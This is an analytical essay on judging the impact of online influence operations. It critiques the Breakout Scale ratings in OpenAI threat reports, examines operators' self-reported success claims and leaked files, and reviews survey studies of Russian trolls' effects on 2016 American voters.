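OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) shows how a rating can be wrong. The operators appeared to work for a Russian marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. Their websites posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. The French-language material praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised the roles of France and the United States there, while the English-language material attacked Ukraine and its supporters.

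When OpenAI first reported on Stop News in October 2024, it rated the operation Category Three, largely because of several "information partnerships" it seemed to have with websites in the UK. This was a reasonable use of the rules, because if real British websites had agreed to carry the articles, people outside the operation were spreading its content.

The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, and several open-source researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the British websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. In Nimmo's terms, the websites were additional insertion points, not breakouts. In October 2025 OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation to Category Two, for activity on several platforms without significant breakout to authentic communities.

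By then the operation was also making short videos, some with an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI published unusually full figures for this stage:

- The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.
- The newsreader's YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 followers each.
- The TikTok channel had posted 56 videos, which had 5,855 likes between them, or about 105 each. The most popular had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87.
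- The YouTube channel had posted 50 videos, which had about 255,000 views between them, or about 5,100 each.

A total of 250,000 views is modest for a year of work, but it is more than many operations in OpenAI's reports got. Under Nimmo's rules, the views did not affect the rating, because OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared the videos further or that the media had cited them. A reader who sees only "Category Two" therefore cannot tell whether the operation had 400 views or 250,000.

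Stop News kept its original Category Three rating for a year, based on partnerships its operators had faked, which made the operation look more successful than it was. The operators may well have faked the partnerships for that reason, to impress either visitors to the site or a client.

A similar doubt applies to some Category Four ratings. In the Rudnev case, OpenAI could not confirm how regional news outlets in Argentina had received and accepted the campaign's articles. If editors chose the articles on merit, that was breakout. If the campaign paid for the space, the articles were closer to advertisements, and their appearance on a news site was another insertion point. The Rybar network's list of services for clients, which one of its users asked ChatGPT to translate, included such paid publications in French-language media.

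### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's rating for the International Burke Institute in August 2026 is harder to check than its rating for Stop News. The institute claimed to be based in Israel and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI examined 36 of the articles that the website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute had its own "sovereignty index", which made Russia look good and Western countries look bad.

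OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, which it described as "multiple platforms, with some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Its figures suggest the operation was weak everywhere except on Telegram, where the channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Those Telegram followers outnumber the 1,900 people who followed the Stop News newsreader on each platform. But if the operators ran the channels themselves, the followers were at the insertion point. Category Three requires other people to take the content into new communities on more than one platform, and OpenAI's account does not describe anyone doing so. OpenAI may have seen sharing that it did not report. The size of the Telegram following may also have influenced the rating, although follower counts are not part of the rules and 255,000 YouTube views did not raise Stop News's rating.

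Outsiders could correct the Stop News rating only after OpenAI had said what it was based on. VIGINUM could examine the British websites and report that the partnerships were false. Nobody can check unspecified "indications of breakout" in this way. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Burke Institute's website also listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied, but OpenAI did not use that partnership to justify its rating.

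OpenAI thought the institute mattered less for its audience than for its infrastructure, because the operators could later have put the expert profiles, borrowed scholarship and index to wider use. The scale does not measure this potential, because it describes only what content has done so far. OpenAI's newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* made a similar criticism of public metrics in February 2026. It argued that anyone who still judged China's influence operations by likes and retweets was "missing the point", because those operations combined online manipulation with offline coercion. Several researchers have proposed ways to measure influence operations without relying on breakout.

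### What a rating leaves out

The Breakout Scale is ordinal, so it ranks operations without measuring the distances between them. A Four is not twice a Two, and the step from Two to Three need not equal the step from Five to Six. It therefore makes no sense to average the ratings in a year's threat reports and compare the result with the previous year's.

The categories are ordered only by how many boundaries the content has crossed, regardless of how many people are on either side of each boundary. Nimmo mentions a pro-Trump Facebook network that a Ukrainian man ran with his 13-year-old child. News reports called it "massive" because of its total engagement, but it stayed on Facebook and within a single, large community, so it belonged in Category One. Another operation could reach Category Four through an article on a small regional news site that only a few hundred people read.

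Nimmo argues that content which stays in a community may strengthen the beliefs people already hold there but has little chance of converting anyone else. That is a good reason if the operators want to change minds. If they want people who already agree with them to vote, donate or march, a large, closed community may be what they need, yet the scale would put their operation at the bottom.

One incident can set the rating for a whole campaign. In the invented harbour example, if the sixty fake islanders post on Facebook and X and only each other's accounts reply, the campaign is a Two. If a real newspaper then quotes one of them in the last paragraph of a story about the ferry timetable, the campaign becomes a Four, even though the other 59 accounts and the forty articles are no more successful than before.

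Rating the parts of an operation separately reduces this problem. OpenAI did this for Bogus Bylines in October 2026, rating the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. OpenAI also uses phrases such as "towards the low end of Category 4". These phrases are useful warnings, but Nimmo's paper has no rule for placing an operation within a category, so two investigators could easily mean different things by them.

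A Category Four rating also depends on what counts as media. Nimmo's paper defines traditional media as outlets whose main business is not online production, such as newspapers, magazines and broadcasters, and requires the content to appear in the outlet's main form of publication, so a newspaper's tweet would not be enough. On a strict reading, many of the websites behind the recent Category Four ratings would not qualify. Bot Mutiny notes that one outlet for the Iranian articles was the community section of the American political site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication, so publishing there was not much harder than posting on Facebook.

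The definition is probably outdated, since an online-only outlet can have editors, high standards and far more readers than a printed one. But raters who drop it need another way to separate a news outlet from a website that publishes anything. OpenAI's usual description of Category Four, "breakout to mainstream media", doesn't provide one. An easy test would be whether someone outside the operation read the article and decided to publish it.

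Category Six reflects urgency as well as impact. An operation that calls for violence gets a Six even if nobody has seen the call. This is why Nimmo places the Houston rallies in Category Six despite their tiny turnout. He says that investigators should treat any such operation as an imminent threat until they have proof to the contrary, and they can downgrade it afterwards. This rule is useful for deciding which operations to look at first, but it works poorly for published statements of impact, because a single fake islander with no followers could move the harbour campaign from One to Six by telling people to burn the diggers.

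Category Six also depends on consequence, which requires the kind of evidence that Nimmo designed the scale to avoid. An investigator can establish the lower categories by finding the newspaper article or the celebrity's speech. For Category Six, the investigator has to show that the operation caused a policy response or some other concrete action. This is easy for the resignations at the Democratic National Committee, which followed directly from the leak, but most decisions have more causes. It is also unclear how concrete an action has to be. Antoniuk reports that some of Dark Clark's false claims led to official denials, but OpenAI rated it Category Five.

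### Searching for breakout

A low rating depends on investigators looking for wider spread and finding none. They can show that a newspaper quoted a fake account by producing the article, but they cannot check every newspaper, radio programme and private group to show that none did. The weight that "no evidence of breakout" deserves depends on how hard they looked, which languages they could read and whether platforms had already deleted the relevant posts. Threat reports seldom include these details.

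Some low ratings have better support than others. OpenAI rated activity by the Russian operation Doppelganger Category Two after examining how its posts had performed. Typical posts on X had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which pointed to fake amplification. On the humour site 9GAG, most of the few upvotes came from accounts that also posted the campaign's content, and there were up to 200 downvotes. The investigators had good reasons to discount these apparent signs of spread, which is much stronger evidence for a low rating than a search that finds no signs at all.

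A search also has to match the rating's own terms. OpenAI rated the China-origin campaigns of June 2026 Category One, for "activity spanning one platform", but the same report describes one of them as generating comments that appeared on multiple platforms. Under Nimmo's rules, a campaign on several platforms with no breakout is Category Two. The difference hardly matters for the public, but it does matter that the company with the most experience of the scale seems to have applied one of its simplest rules inconsistently.

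### Would two investigators agree?

Nimmo describes the scale's criteria as measurable, replicable and transparent. Replicable criteria should lead different investigators with the same evidence to the same category, but his paper does not report a test of this.

Such a test would not be difficult. Researchers could take the evidence for OpenAI's 30 operations, remove the ratings, and ask several investigators from different organisations to rate each one independently. They would then need to allow for agreement by chance, because most operations fall into the lowest categories and two people who guessed "Two" most of the time would often agree. A common statistic for this is Cohen's kappa:

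κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two investigators each place 18 of the 30 operations in Category Two, six in Category One and six in Category Four, and that they agree on 21. Their observed agreement is 0.70. With those proportions, they would agree by chance 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44 of the time. Kappa is then 0.26 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.46, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A version of kappa for ordered categories would treat a One against a Two as a smaller disagreement than a One against a Five.

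The results would show which category boundaries investigators disagree on. The boundaries of Categories Three and Four seem the most likely, judging by Stop News, the Burke Institute and the online outlets. If most of the disagreement were there, clearer definitions of breakout and media might be enough to fix it.

This matters more because Nimmo now works for OpenAI, the scale's most prominent user. He devised the scale before OpenAI published any threat reports, so he didn't design it to suit them, but he now uses it to help judge how much harm people did with his employer's product. The original paper also had industry connections. Facebook had given Nimmo data for his wider research, and Google, Facebook and Twitter gave unrestricted funding to Brookings, the think tank that published the paper. Brookings said that donations had not influenced the findings.

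OpenAI has published Category Four ratings and one Category Five, and it initially rated Stop News too high, so it does not seem to be trying to make every operation look harmless. An outside rater would remove most of the doubt, but there is little sign of one. For instance, when the Council on Foreign Relations wrote about the Burke Institute, it repeated OpenAI's rating.

### The case for a simple shared scale

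Despite these faults, investigators have good reasons to want a scale like this one. In the introduction to *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022), Dean Jackson and Victoria Smith write that people came to the field from cybersecurity, counterextremism and other professions, bringing different habits. A third of respondents to a 2020 survey of the field named the lack of shared standards as an important concern. Jackson and Smith argue that common standards help researchers recognise flawed investigations, and that exaggerated findings can cause false alarms and bad policy.

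Small teams can use the Breakout Scale because an independent researcher with a web browser can look for a newspaper article or a politician's post, whereas measuring unique viewers or changes in opinion requires a platform's help or a survey. The scale applies to any actor, so the same six categories can describe a Russian network, a domestic conspiracy theory or a government's official messaging. It also helps investigators avoid mistaking volume for impact, because someone who discovers thousands of accounts and millions of posts still has to ask whether anybody outside the network noticed.

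The scale's greatest advantage is that an investigator can attach a specific, checkable event to each rating. One operation's Category Three rating, given because British websites agreed to carry its articles, was wrong, and within a year other researchers had shown why. They could not have refuted a rating as vague as "limited impact". If every rating came with the incident that justified it, a link to the evidence and a list of the places the investigators had searched, readers could correct other ratings in the same way.

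## Operators' own claims of success

Investigators looking for breakout usually start from a public post and trace how it spread. Sometimes they can also read the operators' own account of how the campaign went. Most operators are paid by someone who wants to know what the money achieved.

### Why operators exaggerate

In the invented harbour campaign, the marketing firm sends the shipping company a weekly report. The company can't ask the islanders what changed their minds, and it can't easily hire an auditor for a secret campaign, so it has to rely on the firm's reports. When support for the harbour falls, the firm takes credit for the whole drop, because its next contract depends on the claimed effect and the company has no way to disprove it.

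Government teams have the same problem inside one hierarchy, where team leaders, department heads and their superiors would all rather pass on good news. In the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, the internal reports also dealt with wages, hiring and firing, so the staff had personal reasons to look productive.

The results of influence work are unusually easy to exaggerate because changing someone's mind produces nothing that a superior can count, whereas fraud brings in money. In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam run from Cambodia whose operators used ChatGPT for daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take in the final payment. A supervisor would notice if those sums never arrived. Even so, OpenAI could not verify the scammers' messages, which implied that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of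 dollars a day.

Operators sometimes report setbacks. The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement admitted that platforms had quickly removed many of the operation's accounts. The admission is more believable than a boast because people seldom invent their own failures, but it would also have been an excuse for a campaign that had found no audience.

### How the reports reach investigators

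Operators increasingly reveal their reports to AI companies by asking a chatbot to write, translate or polish them. The China-origin operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to edit work reports. According to OpenAI, one operator in the Burke Institute case repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of posts from a set of Telegram channels. These may have been for a superior, but they could also have been for the operator's own use.

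An AI company sees these reports while the operators are still writing them, and it knows the date of every draft. It may also see how the operators exaggerate. In the October 2026 case, they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could present as their own work, according to BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian article based on other outlets' summaries. A finished report would have listed those incidents without showing where they came from. But the company sees only what the operators typed or pasted, so it may not know who received the report or whether that person believed it.

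The other main source is leaked archives, which can contain budgets, plans and correspondence from years of work, but whoever leaked them chose what to include and could have altered it. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes two investigations of Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories, a consortium of journalists, used leaked internal documents to report that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over the network. In July, All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude.

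How far investigators should trust a document depends on its purpose. An invoice for a chatbot subscription is good evidence that the network bought one, because invoices are not written to impress superiors. A quarterly summary of achievements may be, so it deserves much more suspicion, even if it comes from the same leak.

### How to check a claim

A success report mixes claims about what the operators did with claims about what happened as a result. Suppose that the harbour firm tells its client that it provoked a strike by the island's ferry workers. An investigator can test this in four ways:

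- **Matching artefact.** The investigator looks for something that the firm made and that also turned up in public, such as a leaflet with the same wording as a draft in the chatbot's records. A general resemblance is weaker, since ferry workers can complain about harbours without help.
- **Timing.** The draft should be older than the public leaflet. If the firm first mentioned the strike two days after the local paper did, it may simply have read the paper.
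- **Independent trace.** Somebody outside the operation should have recorded the event without relying on the firm's material. A photograph that the firm sent to its client does not qualify, but a police record of the picket does.
- **Other possible causes.** The investigator asks whether the strike would have happened anyway. If the ferry company had just cut wages, the leaflet may have made no difference.

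The first three tests help establish that the firm did what it says it did. Only the last concerns what would have happened without the firm's work, and it is usually the hardest to settle.

An example with invented numbers shows why a claim is weak evidence on its own. Before reading the report, the investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the firm helped to cause the strike, or odds of 1 to 9. Firms of this sort claim credit for 90 per cent of the events they cause and, because they look for incidents to claim, for 60 per cent of the events they don't. The claim is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if it is true as if it is false, so it raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14 per cent.

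The investigator then finds a draft of the leaflet in the chatbot's records, dated a week before the strike. Suppose such a draft would turn up in half of the cases where the firm was involved and in one in a hundred of the cases where it was not. The draft is then 50 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the probability of the claim to about 89 per cent. The draft is convincing because it would rarely exist if the firm were lying, whereas the firm would probably have made the claim either way.

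### Dark Clark

OpenAI named the Russian operation Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", a persona the operators apparently used to run the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk, the center described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Lautman reports that the operators hired, paid and directed local researchers. The evidence suggests that these employees did not know they were working for Russians, and much of their output was original research.

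OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the center. They would look good in a report to a superior in Russia, who could open the website and count them. But the operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and research on the Indian diaspora does not obviously do that. The center may have been cover for other work or a way to build credibility for later use. In either case, the number of articles is weak evidence of influence.

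According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. This limits the artefact test, because for most of the claims OpenAI had only the operators' description and whatever it could find in public. It did have the original in some cases, where the operators had used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

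In the best-documented claim, the operators reported that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as the regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Ukrainians honour and whom many Poles associate with massacres of Polish civilians. BlackSeaNews adds that the schools received the instructions on 21 May, and that the events were to last 10 to 15 minutes and honour three Ukrainian political figures as part of a national day of cultural and linguistic diversity.

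According to Lautman, the operators told their superiors that some schools had obeyed and sent back photographs. They also claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish media, accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America. OpenAI found matching stories in both countries' press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

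This claim does well on the first three tests. The published stories match the operators' account. According to BlackSeaNews, the fake came to light two months after the email, when Ukraine's embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. Neither had an interest in making the Russians look successful, so their responses are independent evidence of the email, but not of how many schools obeyed it. The only evidence of that in the public accounts is the operators' word and their photographs, which could show a real Bandera event, an ordinary school assembly or a handful of helpful teachers.

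The operators' claim is weaker on the fourth test, because they can take credit for the story from Peru but not for the grievance that made it worth printing. Poles and Ukrainians had been arguing about Bandera for decades, and OpenAI wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles". Without the email, a Polish newspaper with an interest in Bandera might well have run another story about him that week, and the politician might have made a similar comment.

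The operators tried something similar in Ecuador. BlackSeaNews reports that a fake directive told schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the founder of the American military contractor Blackwater. It says that some schools held the ceremony, the regional media treated this as a scandal, and the education minister condemned it. If that account is right, it is better evidence that schools obeyed than anything from Peru, because the minister was reacting to ceremonies that had taken place.

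Other claims look much weaker. Lautman notes that the operators took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had already linked both to Politology. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, but OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. The operators may therefore have been reporting their own colleagues' work or claiming credit for another group's.

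This makes the collars hard to use as evidence. An investigator who believes the claim will treat it as a clue that the two groups are the same, while one who already thinks the groups are different will treat it as proof that the operators lied. Neither can use the claim to settle the other question without separate evidence, such as shared staff or payments. BlackSeaNews states that Politology ran the campaign, but Antoniuk reports only that the evidence suggested a connection.

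| What the operators claimed | Evidence from outside the operation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A fake email told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine | The embassy's inquiry, the ministry's warning, and stories in the Peruvian and Polish press | How many schools obeyed, and whether Polish readers thought worse of Ukraine |
| A fake directive led schools in Ecuador to hold a loyalty ceremony | Regional news coverage and the minister's condemnation | Whether it changed anyone's view of Noboa |
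| They were behind the Cartier story and the graffiti about Milei | Earlier reporting linked both to Politology | Whether these operators had any part in either |

OpenAI warned that the operators' claims of impact could not be "taken at face value", since they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. Their reports can still give investigators leads. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that they revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. An investigator who reads about a forged letter in a prompt, for example, knows what to search for.

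### Is Dark Clark a Category Five?

A Category Five requires a celebrity or politician to repeat an operation's message. OpenAI most likely based its rating on the Polish politician's reaction to the school events. If the politician treated the events as a sign that Ukraine was exporting extremism, that repeated the operators' message and would qualify under the rule, even though a comment from one of 720 members of the European Parliament is much less significant than Donald Trump repeating a claim in a campaign speech. If the politician only condemned Bandera, the case is weaker, because Polish politicians have often done so without Russian influence.

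Officials also denied some of the operation's stories, as Bolivia's government did with the fake recording about water supplies in La Paz. Nimmo counts hostile coverage towards Category Four because it introduces the content to new people, so by analogy a denial might count as amplification. A minister who denies a rumour on television similarly brings it to viewers who had never heard it, and some of them may remember only the rumour.

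A better reason not to count an official's denial is that Category Five requires speakers to lend the message their own credibility, and an official who denies a story uses that credibility against it. Counting denials would also make ratings depend on how readily government press offices issue them. The same forged letter would get a Five in a country whose ministry promptly warned schools and perhaps a Four in a country whose ministry ignored it, even though the second country's schools were in more danger.

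A denial also doesn't always mean that a story has spread far. According to Antoniuk, at least some of the operation's stories spread far enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond, and Bolivia's may be one of them. But in Peru the ministry's warning followed an embassy's inquiry, and a single diplomat noticing the story would be enough to prompt one. Investigators would do better to list denials as evidence that a story existed and had reached officials, and to leave them out of the category.

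A Five could instead be too low because of the school ceremonies. Category Six covers operations that lead to a policy response or some other concrete action, and gathering pupils to honour Bandera is a concrete action. The teachers would not have done it without the email, so the operation's effect is unusually clear. If the Ecuadorian account is accurate, the ceremonies there are among the better-established effects on behaviour in any of OpenAI's cases.

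However, the schools obeyed a forged order because they thought it came from their employer, not because the operators had persuaded them of anything. The email went directly to the schools, so they were the insertion point, in Nimmo's terms, and the events were material for the story that followed. A fraudster who gets an accountant to pay a fake invoice also causes a concrete action, but that would not count as public influence. A Six would fit if the story had led to a decision, such as a Polish ministry cancelling a joint event with Ukraine.

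Nimmo's wording doesn't exclude the schools, so an investigator who applied it literally could defend a Six. The ministry's warning might even count as a policy response, but on that reading almost any forgery would reach the top category as soon as a government noticed it. Five is the more sensible rating for the Lima story if the politician really did repeat its message, and Four if not. The Social Research Center would rate much lower on its own, since its dozens of articles seem to have involved no comparable breakout. A single rating for the whole operation hides this difference.

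### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation in the same report is easier to assess because its rating does not depend on the operators' own claims. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under seven invented names by searching for those names. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, according to Antoniuk. Anyone can repeat the search, and each article with a fake author is itself the matching artefact.

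The operators used ChatGPT to refine long English-language articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Bot Mutiny reports that the outlets included Middle East Monitor, a website based in Britain. The operators also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial company running the campaign for a client, but could not identify the company.

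A client who received a report of "almost 100 articles" could not judge the operation's success from that total alone. It includes syndicated articles, so an editor may have accepted one piece that then appeared in several places. About a dozen outlets carried the articles, an average of roughly eight each. Several editors may have come to trust the invented journalists and kept publishing them, which would be a real achievement, or most of the articles may have gone to a few undemanding venues, such as the unreviewed community section of Daily Kos. Either a breakdown by outlet or the number of pitches that editors rejected would help separate these possibilities.

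None of this affects the Category Four rating, which would be the same with one genuine placement or a hundred.

The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian on political subjects. OpenAI found relatively few likes, views or replies, and rated the commenting Category Two. Operators reporting on both the articles and the comments can choose what to emphasize. Someone who wanted to impress the client could lead with the outlet that had nearly 2 million Facebook followers and mention only that a large number of comments had been posted. Both statements would be accurate, but the client would overestimate how many people had read the material.

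### "Cyber special operations"

The Chinese status updates in OpenAI's February 2026 report mostly describe the operation's size and methods. A person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit these periodic updates on what the user called "cyber special operations". The updates suggested that the effort had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, partly supported by AI models that the operators ran themselves. The user described dozens of tactics, such as filing abusive complaints against dissidents' accounts, forging documents, and impersonating American officials to frighten critics.

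OpenAI could not count the staff or the accounts, so it searched public sources for traces of the tactics. It found online activity "consistent with some of the tactics this user described", which is a weaker result than a match. Dissidents lose social media accounts for several reasons, including automated errors, and people with no connection to the police can also file complaints. A forged document is better evidence if its details match the update, because few other people would have had a reason to forge it.

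The campaign against Sanae Takaichi provides the strongest check on operators' claims. OpenAI confirmed that the campaign had taken place by tracing a hashtag from the status report, but the posts' tiny audiences were little evidence that it had worked.

Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had not caused, whereas the Chinese user seems to have described real work with little visible result. Two cases are too few to show that Chinese police units report more honestly than Russian contractors. The difference may come from what each superior asked for. Staff can truthfully give counts of accounts and posts to an official who wants to see activity, but when a client wants headlines, some contractors will take credit for headlines that other people produced.

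### GoLaxy and the Social Design Agency

Two leaks show the same pressures in companies that sell influence to governments. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents covered a system that would use AI to profile people and generate propaganda tailored to them. They also mentioned work on Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election, and profiles of 117 members of the United States Congress. GoLaxy denied working on Hong Kong or on elections.

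These are mostly claims about what the company could do, and a company that wants government contracts has reason to inflate them. A file on a member of Congress is evidence that GoLaxy collected information. To show that GoLaxy used it, investigators would need to find an account or a message sent to somebody, and to show influence they would also need the recipient's reaction. The denial is weak evidence, because GoLaxy would have reason to deny the work whether or not it had done it. Investigators could still use the documents as they use Dark Clark's reports, by searching for the accounts and themes the company described.

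The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, made claims about its results in its internal files. It was one of the contractors behind Doppelganger, a campaign that cloned the websites of Western newspapers and promoted the copies with fake accounts. A group of European news organisations obtained a large set of the files in 2024. The United States Justice Department released some of the company's planning documents in a court filing the same month the group published its findings, so the leak is unlikely to be a wholesale fabrication.

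According to the journalists, the company recorded 33.9 million comments by its "Russian Digital Army" in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The company was reporting on itself, and the figure counts only output. It is compatible with the signs of fake amplification that OpenAI found in Doppelganger's posts, since a network can post millions of comments that almost nobody reads.

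Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files for *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. He argued that the company misled its overseers in the Kremlin about its success, and that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. On his reading, investigations, fact-checks and official warnings were meant to harm the campaign, but they also gave the contractors, for use with their clients, evidence of impact that they could not have produced alone.

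The argument explains why the campaign kept its funding despite so little authentic engagement. Files in which contractors exaggerate are good evidence of what they told the Kremlin, but they cannot establish that the campaign had no effect on readers, because the company had no reliable way to find out. They also do not show whether Russian officials believed the reports. An official whose own budget depended on the campaign might have passed them on without believing them.

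Rid's reading also complicates the independent-trace test. When a newspaper covers an operation because a threat report exposed it, the coverage is evidence that the operation existed, but not of how far it had spread beforehand. Investigators who count media mentions therefore need to separate articles that carried the operation's story from articles about the operation, and to check which came first. A contractor reporting to the Kremlin has a strong incentive to count both kinds together.

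## Effects on beliefs and votes

Researchers can sometimes check whether a campaign changed people's minds by estimating its persuasion effect, which is the change in belief or behaviour that results from seeing a message. This requires estimating what people who saw the operation's posts would have believed or done had they not seen them.

### Why readers and non-readers differ

The simplest method is to compare people who saw the posts with people who didn't, but it can be badly misleading. In the harbour example, suppose that one islander in ten reads the fake newspaper. After the campaign, 26.5 per cent of its readers support the harbour, compared with 51.5 per cent of the other islanders. This 25-point gap overstates the newspaper's effect, because a newspaper that attacks the harbour mostly attracts people who already dislike it. Before the campaign, 37 per cent of its future readers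 supported the harbour, compared with 57 per cent of everyone else, so 20 points of the gap existed before the first article appeared.

Researchers can remove that part of the gap by questioning the same people before and after. Support fell by 10.5 points among readers and by 5.5 points among the others, who had only the engineer's news about the cost to react to. If that news alone would have lowered support equally in both groups, the newspaper caused the remaining 5 points of the drop among its readers, which is half a point averaged across the island.

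The weakness in this estimate is the assumption that the news affected both groups equally. Readers who already distrusted the project may have reacted to it more strongly. If the news lowered their support for the harbour by 7.5 points, the newspaper's effect was 3 points instead of 5. A survey can't be used to determine which is correct.

Other errors make an operation look weaker than it was. If the newspaper reaches only convinced opponents, it will seem ineffective even if it could have persuaded undecided islanders. Islanders who never open it may also hear its stories from neighbours who do, which shrinks the difference between readers and non-readers.

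### Russian posts in American feeds, 2016

The most detailed study of a real operation's effect on voters concerns the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter in 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details. A polling firm surveyed them three times between April and late October 2016, and asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected every post that the accounts followed by each respondent had made in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion in total. They used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to count the Russian posts in each respondent's feed.

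Eady and colleagues count a post as an exposure if it would have appeared in a person's feed, whether or not the person looked at it. By that measure, 63 per cent of Twitter users had at least one exposure, which they scaled up to about 32 million Americans. Most of the posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

Exposure to the operation was very uneven among the 32 million. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and ten per cent for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, when the agency was busiest, the average respondent was exposed to about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent was exposed to none. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the operation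 mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

The researchers tested whether respondents with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views differently between April and October. The survey covered eight policy issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border and tariffs on China, along with respondents' ideology and how far apart they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton were. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in these views. Two results were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither suggested that the posts had made people see the candidates as further apart.

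A study can find no significant relationship simply because it is too small, so Eady and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which show how large an effect the data can exclude. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could exclude effects above 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). That rules out a dramatic change in attitudes, but the tests could have missed an effect many times larger than that of ordinary advertising. In a field experiment they cite for comparison, targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations.

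The estimate for votes is easier to interpret. The researchers used their model to predict how the respondents would have voted with no Russian posts in their feeds. The predicted vote for Trump fell by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with small effects in either direction.

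Eady and colleagues compare this interval with Trump's lead in Wisconsin, which was 0.77 points. A rise of 0.78 points would apply only to Twitter users, who were about 21 per cent of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the rise across the electorate would be 0.16 points. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, so the lead would change by about 0.33 points, less than half of Trump's margin. Clinton would also have needed other states to win the election.

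The study's estimate for heavily exposed users rests on few people, since one per cent of its 1,496 respondents is only about 15. Its count of exposure includes posts that respondents never looked at, which tends to make any real effect look smaller. Users also chose whom to follow. The survey design accounts for fixed traits, such as lifelong party loyalty, but not for anything that changed during the campaign and affected both a person's feed and their vote. The authors say they cannot confidently call the relationships causal.

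The study also covers only part of the Russian effort. It leaves out Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and it cannot measure the effect of the hacked Democratic emails, which reached voters mainly through the press. If a Russian story persuaded a journalist or politician who then repeated it to everyone, the comparison would miss the effect, because people with and without Russian posts in their feeds would have heard it equally. The study raises the possibility that the campaign had its largest effects by "convincing Americans that its campaign was successful" and so weakening trust in elections.

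The posts also date from 2016, before the agency's employees could use chatbots to write them. Better-written posts might persuade more of the people who see them, but better writing alone would not change who sees them or reduce the 106 news posts around them.

### Trolls and bookmakers

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, used surveys they had already conducted for a different project. They had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, once in October and once in November 2017. Twitter then gave them the identities of the agency's accounts. They excluded everyone who had interacted with those accounts before October, which left 44 people who first did so between the surveys and 1,106 who never did.

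The researchers compared the two groups on six outcomes. Four came from the surveys and measured respondents' ideology and feelings about the other party. The other two came from Twitter and measured how many political accounts respondents followed and how many of those belonged to their own side. Interacting with the Russian accounts had no substantial effect on any of the six. Respondents whose feeds already leaned heavily towards their own party were the most likely to interact with the Russian accounts.

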